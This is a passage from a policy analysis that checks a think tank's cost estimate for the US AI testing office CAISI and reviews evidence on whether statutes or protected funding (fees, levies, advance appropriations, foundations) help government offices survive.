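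Both versions use the same cost per employee, about $350,000. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal operating costs, because NIST's ratio in 2025 was 1.78.

The table gives IFP's costs for the equipped version. Dividing each by the exact cost per employee, $351,360, gives almost a whole number of people, so these evidently include only staff costs.

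| Workstream | $ million | Technical staff implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Track AI progress and run the tests | 13.7 | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | 148 |

The remaining $32 million pays for support staff and non-staff costs. IFP added 10 percent to staff costs for overhead. It then added 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing.

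For one employee, the $351,360 becomes $386,500 with overhead. Contracts add $38,600 and computing $30,900, for a final cost of about $456,000.

### Checking the sum

The stated costs add up to slightly less than $84 million. The four workstreams, with overhead, contracts and computing, come to $67.5 million before support staff. IFP says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, which would raise the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

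A total of $84 million requires about 37 support staff, or one for every four technical employees. IFP may have applied its ratio separately to leadership, operations and other support teams, which would produce a larger headcount. IFP also describes the total as "up to" $84 million, which suggests that it chose the high end of a range.

| Part of the equipped version | $ million |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | 52.0 |
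| Support staff, inferred from the total | 12.7 |
| Overhead | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.7 |
| Total | 84.0 |

IFP may also have counted some overhead twice, since the multiplier of 1.8 already covers internal operations. Without the extra 10 percent, the total would be about $76 million. Neither problem changes the overall conclusion.

### Which assumption matters most

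IFP multiplies the number of staff by a cost per person, so anyone can change one assumption and recalculate. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Change to the equipped version | New total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Average salary of $145,500, as NIST plans for its new CAISI positions | 63 |
| Salaries 50 percent higher, with no other cost rising | 102 |
| Salaries 50 percent higher, with all other costs rising in proportion | 126 |
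| Twice as much computing | 90 |
| Ten times as much computing | 135 |
| No work on sharing findings, international standards or industry | 68 |
| Only the tasks of the limited version | 26 |

The choice of tasks affects the total most because it determines the number of staff, which is about 185 in the equipped version and about 57 in the limited one. Pay affects the total just as directly, but federal rules keep it within a fairly narrow range, and nothing similar limits the number of staff. IFP set that number after talking to people at organizations that evaluate AI and looking at staffing elsewhere, including at the British institute. Another analyst could reasonably choose 120 or 250.

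IFP's assumption about computing is the one most likely to be badly wrong. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $30,900 per employee would keep fewer than two advanced chips running all year for each person. Testing a model with a small computing budget can make it look safer than it is, and the British institute can draw on a large public supply of computing. If CAISI had to buy a comparable supply, its computing could cost several times what IFP assumed.

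IFP also expects that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. That looks optimistic. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would grow from four hours to about 21 hours in a year, and a test built around four-hour tasks would no longer measure the limits of the newest models.

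Two outside comparisons suggest that IFP's cost per person is low. NIST requested $16.05 million for 34 new CAISI positions, or about $520,000 per position once NIST has filled them all. At that rate, IFP's 185 employees would cost about $96 million. The British institute has a budget of about $88 million and roughly 100 technical staff, or about $880,000 per technical employee. At that rate, IFP's 148 technical employees would cost $130 million. Both comparisons are rough, since NIST's new money may also support existing staff and the British budget pays for outside research.

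### Other figures for the same office

| Source of the figure | Yearly sum | 2026 appropriation as a share |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, the House bill | $20 million | 50% |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | 38% |
| The President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 37% |
| IFP, equipped version | $84 million | 12% |
| Representative Obernolte | about $100 million | 10% |
| Britain's share of government spending, applied to the US | $850 million | 1% |

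The President's request is almost the same as IFP's limited estimate. The match is weak evidence for either figure, because IFP knew the President's figure when it published its own. IFP also points out that the administration prepared its request before Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which are both much better at hacking than earlier models.

Obernolte told a July hearing that CAISI needs "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported, but its article gives no breakdown. His figure is 19 percent above IFP's equipped version, but he has proposed giving CAISI work that IFP didn't price, such as licensing auditors, so the two are compatible. He may have known IFP's figure when he chose his own.

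The $850 million figure is IFP's calculation of what the United States would spend if it gave AI testing the same share of its total budget as Britain does. IFP doesn't show the inputs, and the result is hard to reproduce. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, about four times the British government's roughly £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion). Four times the British institute's $88 million is about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending, but a fair comparison would need the same measure for both countries.

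Even a correct ratio would be a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same for a small country as for a large one. A country with a tenth of Britain's budget could match Britain's share with under $9 million a year. That would pay for about 19 employees at IFP's cost per person, and they would have the same models to test as everyone else.

National budgets also cover different things. Britain's central government pays for a national health service and most schooling in England, while American states and private insurers pay much of the equivalent cost. Using the ratio also assumes that the British institute's budget is correct, although the government cut it in April 2026 and promised more in October. If the extra money brings that budget from £66 million to £100 million a year, the same reasoning would raise the American "requirement" by about half, even if CAISI's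 duties stayed the same.

At IFP's cost per person, $850 million would pay for about 1,860 employees, compared with about 2,550 at all of NIST in 2026. IFP recommends $84 million and uses the ratio only to argue that this amount is modest.

### Pricing duties that Congress hasn't settled

Obernolte expected to know more about CAISI's needs by the time his bill was ready for the House floor, according to Roll Call. The authorized sum stayed at $20 million when the House Science Committee added to CAISI's duties in June. According to the committee's record, the additions were standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and the tracking of AI systems that do AI research.

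IFP's method gives a rough cost for such additions. If each of the three needed five technical employees, a number assumed here for illustration, the 15 people and their share of support, contracts and computing would cost $8.5 million a year. That is more than 40 percent of the amount the bill authorizes, though some of the work overlaps with tasks IFP had already counted.

CAISI's duties can also shrink. IFP's list comes from a plan that recommends actions but doesn't legally require them, and another President could replace it. About $16 million of the $84 million would pay for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, but in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In a letter that month, Sen. Budd's office (2026) defended publication, arguing that open findings help future researchers. If the ban lasts, CAISI won't need all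 of the $16 million.

Congress has to choose a figure every year anyway, so uncertainty is a better reason to revise an estimate annually than to wait. An estimate broken down by task would at least let a committee see how much removing a duty would save.

### Work that others could do

AI companies already test their own models, and outside auditors could do more testing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a July bill that would require independent audits of companies developing advanced AI. If organizations outside CAISI took over half the work in IFP's third workstream, CAISI's estimated total cost would fall by about $11 million.

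IFP partly accepts this objection. It assigned few people to measuring general ability because it says industry is already very good at that, and few to research on hidden backdoors because outsiders can do much of it.

Some work is harder to hand over to the private sector. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from a think tank aligned with the President, calls for more funding and says the government has a role "that the private sector cannot fill", for example in anticipating where AI is heading. IFP adds that some tests need classified information, and that companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors. Audits also create public work, because someone has to decide who is qualified to do them. CAISI would spend less supervising ten auditors than repeating their tests, but it would still need money for the supervision.

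### Hiring

More money won't help if CAISI can't hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* predicts that the Commerce Department will face "immense institutional challenges" in carrying out the AI Action Plan, which needs broad and deep expertise. IFP's equipped version of CAISI would have more than twice as many staff as NIST's entire AI program, which was budgeted for the equivalent of 82 full-time employees in 2026. Hiring 150 people would take two and a half years at five a month, the rate of the hypothetical Office of Model Testing.

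A first-year appropriation of $84 million would therefore probably leave a large sum unspent, which opponents could cite as proof that the office didn't need it. The House bill's limit on technical experts could slow hiring further.

More money can ease some hiring problems. The temporary tours of duty that Michael Kratsios proposed would need funding. IFP says NIST can use special pay authorities to offer senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum, and those salaries would need funding too. Contracts and borrowed staff can also fill some of the gap while hiring proceeds. These points support a larger budget that grows over several years. A committee could start near $27 million and raise the amount as CAISI fills its positions.

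### The interests behind the estimates

IFP wants CAISI to grow, and it signed the April 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation asking appropriators for more money. In its estimate, IFP compares the $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet and to less than an hour of military spending, which would make almost any science program look cheap. Companies can have an interest too. Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, signed the 2025 letter, although it isn't obvious that a stronger tester would benefit the company.

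The White House budget office has the opposite incentive, to keep requests low, so there is no neutral figure. IFP's advantage is that it published the salary, multipliers and shares it used, which let others find the problems described above. Its estimated cost per person also looks low compared with NIST's and Britain's. If IFP's wish for a bigger CAISI inflated the estimate, it most likely inflated the number of staff, which readers have the least evidence to check.

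### What the estimate leaves out

IFP estimated costs for a single typical year, with no schedule for reaching full size and no allowance for inflation. Its $15 million starting point includes half of CAISI's modernization loan, but its listed costs do not include repaying the loan.

The estimate also can't show how much safety the money would buy. IFP's 70 people building tests might produce excellent ones that officials ignore, and a smaller team with the President's attention might have more effect. To compare $26 million with $84 million properly, Congress would need to know which risks only the larger office would find. No one has measured this, and an office that found nothing might have been thorough or might have looked in the wrong places.

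The estimate also excludes what other programs would lose. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take another $74 million, about 9 percent of what NIST's laboratories received in 2026. Unless Congress enlarged the laboratory budget, NIST would have to cut other research by more than the President's proposed reductions to quantum technology and biotechnology combined.

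## Whether a statute or protected funding makes an office last

A fully funded office can still close a year later. CAISI's supporters in Congress want to protect it with a statute. Legislators have tried to protect other public bodies with funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. Political scientists have used records of hundreds of American agencies to measure how much a statute helps. There is less evidence on protected funding, and it comes mostly from individual cases.

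### What the survival studies found

Scholars used to think that government agencies almost never closed. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of 421 federal organizations found that only 27 had closed, but it covered only organizations that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed every agency that opened and closed between those years.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoids this problem by listing the agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official directory and its appendix of defunct agencies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997, which is 59 percent, though Lewis reports 62. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone didn't count, so the US AI Safety Institute probably survived under this definition when it became CAISI.

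Lewis then estimated the risk that an agency still open in a given year would close during that year. He controlled for unemployment, war, the number of new agencies, the party of the President and the House, the arrival of a new administration, whether the agency was temporary and whether it had its own line in the budget. He found that agencies Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those the executive branch created on its own.

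The average risk in his data was about 4 percent a year, which gives an office a 66 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a statute cut the risk to 2 percent, the chance would be 82 percent.

Elections matter about as much. An agency's risk rose by 67 percent when the President came from a different party than the one in office at its creation. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency was less likely to have defenders in either branch. CAISI opened under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and since January 2025 it has worked under a Republican president and Congress. By Lewis's estimates, those two changes together more than tripled its risk. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the return to divided government in January 2027 should by itself cut the risk by about half.

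Lewis also ran his model on 247 agencies whose first budgets he could find, which gives the most direct comparison between statutes and funding. A statute cut the yearly risk of closure by about 60 percent. A first budget ten times as large cut it by about 7 percent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The size of a first budget doesn't show whether the money was protected, so this result doesn't settle whether protected funding helps. But it suggests that CAISI wouldn't be much safer from closure with $84 million than with $10 million.

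*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), a follow-up study, gives two reasons why statutes help agencies last. To close a statutory agency, opponents have to persuade committees, majorities in both chambers and the President, while ending an agency that a President created may take only the President's signature. Statutes also limit how much a President can influence an agency's work, so Congress tends to like the results better and has less reason to close it. Lewis thinks the second reason matters more.

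The follow-up also estimated how much other features helped. These are the chances that an agency would last fifty years.

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the usual White House budget review | about 60% | about 20% |
| Regulates an industry or activity | about 48% | about 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | about 35% | about 25% |

The fifty-year figures are projections, since only agencies that opened in 1946 or 1947 could have reached that age by the end of 1997. The large effect of being exempt from budget review is also hard to interpret, because only 39 agencies were exempt and they included government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts, which differ from ordinary agencies in many other ways. Agencies that financed themselves through sales lasted no longer than the others, but Lewis had so little data on them that a large effect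 in either direction is possible.

Having a separate line in the budget made no detectable difference. This weakens one argument for moving CAISI out of NIST.

Lewis couldn't measure how many supporters each agency had, which he says would be the ideal control. Congress presumably writes statutes for the offices that most of its members want, and those offices would tend to last longer anyway. Some of the benefit he credits to the statute therefore probably comes from popularity. H.R. 9363 passed its committee unanimously, so CAISI may already have much of that advantage.

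His data also leave out research institutions, advisory bodies and any office too small for the official directory, so they probably would not cover CAISI. Closing a small unit attracts less attention than closing an agency, and a secretary can cut a unit's staff to three without closing it. The studies are better evidence of whether an office would exist in ten years than of whether it could test anything.

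Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programs instead of agencies, examining all 2,059 federal programs that Congress established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs were cut, altered or ended at a higher rate after control of Congress changed parties, and terminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. Since each program had a law behind it, the study shows that a law does little to guarantee a program's survival once the people who wrote it have lost power.

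The Berry study is more relevant to funding gaps because it counts cuts as well as closures. But a program that gives out grants or benefits has recipients in many districts who will complain when the money stops. An office that tests AI models has few such recipients, so it may be easier to cut than the average program in the study.

Fiscal pressure doesn't seem to explain many agency closures. According to Lewis, *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) found that it made termination less likely. Closing an agency costs money at first, and a government short of cash can cut the agency's budget instead.

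### British agencies and their ministers

A British government with a majority can repeal almost any law, so a statute should protect an office less in Britain than in the United States. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested the related idea that a new government would close the bodies its rivals had set up. They followed 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed. A shift in the government's political position had no effect on the risk of closure.

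Greasley and Hanretty suggest that governments may hold back from abolishing bodies because they expect their rivals to retaliate, or that the bodies adapt to new ministers quickly enough to survive. A body's function mattered more. Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of abolition that bodies representing interest groups did. Bodies that supplied technical expertise faced about a quarter less risk, although that result could be due to chance.

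James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied executive agencies, which carry out work for departments, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those in the news. Meeting performance targets made no difference to whether an agency survived, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament had some protection from closure.

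That last result is the best statistical evidence that independent income helps an office survive. Neither study covers units like the AI Security Institute, which sits inside a department and answers directly to ministers. But the institute is well known and was created by an earlier government, two features that the James study linked to agency closure.

### Two offices that lost their money and kept their law

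Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. The office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding it. The last appropriation, for fiscal 1996, paid only for "the orderly closure" of the office.

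Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The law still gives the office its duties, a governing board with members from both chambers and an outside advisory council, although the office, board and council have not existed for about thirty years. Lewis's data record OTA as terminated in 1995, but a list of offices established by US law would still include it.

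OTA's critics called it slow, costly and biased, but they mainly argued that other bodies could do its work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to give many of OTA's duties to the Congressional Research Service. An AI testing office faces a similar argument today.

To bring OTA back, Congress would need only to appropriate money and refill the board and the council, but it has not done so. In 2019 the House voted to include $6 million for the office, and the final act dropped it. In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for $6 million again, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, and cited AI as one of the technologies that OTA had anticipated. Their request was about a quarter of OTA's budget in its last full year, which was roughly $22 million.

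Meanwhile, Congress had built a substitute at GAO, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. This made OTA's return less urgent. But GAO's funding isn't secure. In May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut it by $200 million, or about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026).

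Congress's other attempts to get technical help have had similar trouble. Wilson (2026) testified to House appropriators that the House's own AI Center of Excellence had operated "without dedicated staff or funding". The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal commission, has drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. If the bill passed without an appropriation, Congress would have two technology offices that exist in law but do not operate.

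The Administrative Conference of the United States fared better than OTA. This small agency studies how other agencies make rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress created it by statute in 1964 and stopped funding it in 1995, in the same budget season it defunded OTA. As with OTA, the statute stayed in force.

In 2004 Congress authorized about $3 million a year for three years for the Administrative Conference of the United States, then appropriated nothing. It renewed the authorization in 2008 and provided $1.5 million for fiscal 2009. A new chairman took office in 2010, about 15 years after the conference closed.

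The conference cost little, and Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who rarely agreed about administrative law, both testified in its favor. No other agency had taken over its work. The old statute probably helped, because supporters could revive the conference instead of designing a new body. But Congress passed two new laws before it provided any money, so the statute saved less effort than it might appear.

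An agency that studies procedure suffered limited harm from being closed for fifteen years. An AI testing office that closed would lose its staff to private companies within months, and its tests would be out of date by the time it reopened.

### Ways to pay an office without a yearly contest

Some public bodies get their money outside the annual appropriations process or on special terms within it. The table gives one American example of each arrangement.

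| Body | Who pays | What Congress decides each year |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | How much taxpayers contribute, and whether the agency may spend the fees |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Companies with nuclear licenses | The budget, which the fees then repay |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Mainly companies with publicly traded shares | Nothing |
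| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The central bank | Nothing, as long as the bureau stays under a legal cap |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting, until 2025 | Taxpayers | The sum for two years ahead |
| Foundation for the National Institutes of Health | Mostly private donors | Very little |

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was more than $4 million in fiscal 2025, and fees cover well over half the cost of reviewing drugs for people. The FDA can't collect the fees unless it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on the same work, which stops Congress from using them to replace its own contribution.

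Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the present law expires on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate how much companies will pay and what they will get in return, including deadlines for reviews. The companies therefore help set the goals of the people who judge their products, and those goals are mostly about speed. A late renewal would also leave the FDA unable to pay many of its reviewers.

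The FDA can fund drug reviews with company fees because no company can sell a new drug without its approval. AI companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, so a fee per test would give them a reason to stop. CAISI could charge for tests only if a law required companies to have their models tested.

Congress appropriates money to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must recover nearly all of it from the companies it licenses. The commission bills by the hour for reviewing applications and divides most of the remaining cost among license holders as annual fees. Congress can still cut the commission's budget, but it would save almost nothing by doing so.

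The weakness of fee funding is that an office's costs don't fall when fewer companies pay. As nuclear plants closed in the 2010s, the remaining plants owed larger shares of their regulator's costs, and a law that took effect in 2019 capped the annual fee for each reactor. Hourly fees can also discourage newcomers, and in 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. If the number of large AI developers fell, the rest would owe more to New York's RAISE Act office.

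After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board charges those companies a levy based largely on their market value. In 2025, the levy paid for most of the board's budget of about $400 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approves the budget and the levy, and Congress doesn't vote on either.

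Under this design, the companies that fund the board are separate from the audit firms it inspects. An audited company has some interest in its auditor doing the job well, or at least has less to fear from an inspection than the auditor does. Some AI bills propose licensed auditors, and a similar levy on AI developers could pay for supervising and inspecting them.

A levy can't protect the board from the SEC, which appoints its members. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman had the board's chair resign. Congress could also abolish the board. The House voted that spring to do so and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in that year's fast-track budget bill.

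Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis. Its director asks the Federal Reserve, rather than Congress, for whatever the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

A trade association of payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional requirement for an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected the argument seven to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending for stated purposes. It doesn't have to name an exact sum or expire after a year. Under the ruling, Congress could give an AI office a similar standing source of money.

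But nine months later, in February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered employees to stop most work. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees. In July Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

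The funding arrangement had protected the bureau from appropriations committees, but not from a director who didn't want the money. The statute did more to keep it open. Employees' unions and other groups sued, arguing that an acting director can't close a bureau whose duties Congress has written into law, and court orders delayed the mass dismissals for months. The bureau still existed at the end of 2025, although it did far less than before.

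Congress can also appropriate money well before an office needs it, as the CHIPS and Science Act did for semiconductor factories. For about half a century, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television stations, received its money two years in advance so that no single Congress could punish it for a program. Congress kept funding it after its authorization of appropriations expired in 1996.

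In July 2025 Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had already provided to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The corporation began shutting down within weeks. An early appropriation gives an office time to plan, but a later majority can take back whatever the office hasn't spent.

The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropies. Members introduced it in the last Congress and again in this one, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. IFP supports the bill and thinks the foundation could pay for large fellowship programs and joint projects with industry, which are awkward to run under government rules. IFP also says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

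Several research agencies already have such foundations, but taking industry money through them can damage the credibility of research. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health collected money from alcohol companies, which had pledged about two thirds of the cost of a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. The institutes ended the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that officials had courted the industry for funding and that their contacts had undermined the study's credibility. A foundation that took money from an AI company to support tests of that company's models would invite the same suspicion, even if the tests were sound.

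The Commerce Department could also find money for CAISI without a new law. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of its main research account. The department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. This money could come quickly, but officials could withdraw it the following year.

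### Capture and control

Independent income makes an office depend on someone other than the appropriators. The risk of capture, in which an office comes to serve those it is supposed to oversee, is greatest when the payer can refuse to pay or can bargain over the terms. Donors to a foundation can refuse or bargain, and drug companies can bargain every five years. Companies that owe the accounting board's levy can do neither, because a formula sets each company's share.

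Capture is more likely in AI than in most industries. New York's fee will fall on a few very large companies, some of which also decide whether a testing office sees a model before release. A formula would limit their influence over the office's funding. But unless a law required them to provide access, the office would still depend on their goodwill to get it, even if taxpayers funded the office.

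Fees and levies also weaken the legislature's control, which is part of their purpose. Lewis notes that agencies with their own income escape yearly review by both Congress and the President, which could make them less attractive to Congress and so more vulnerable. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that no agency is fully insulated from political pressure, and that what matters is how much of it an agency's protections can withstand.

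The administration's ban on publishing CAISI's assessments gives appropriators a reason to keep some control over CAISI's funding. Congress could make publication a condition of next year's money. If a levy paid for CAISI, the administration could ignore that condition without risking the office's budget, and Congress would have to pass a separate law to require publication.

As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman argued that an independent commission should regulate the nation's waterways because transportation "should be no political football". As President, he had to work with the scattered, independent agencies that this approach had produced, and he came to support a single transport department under the President's control.

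A legislature can compromise by giving an office its own income for a limited time, as Congress does by authorizing drug review fees in five-year terms. The office can plan ahead, and lawmakers get a regular chance to change the terms. But the income can lapse if lawmakers don't renew it before it expires.
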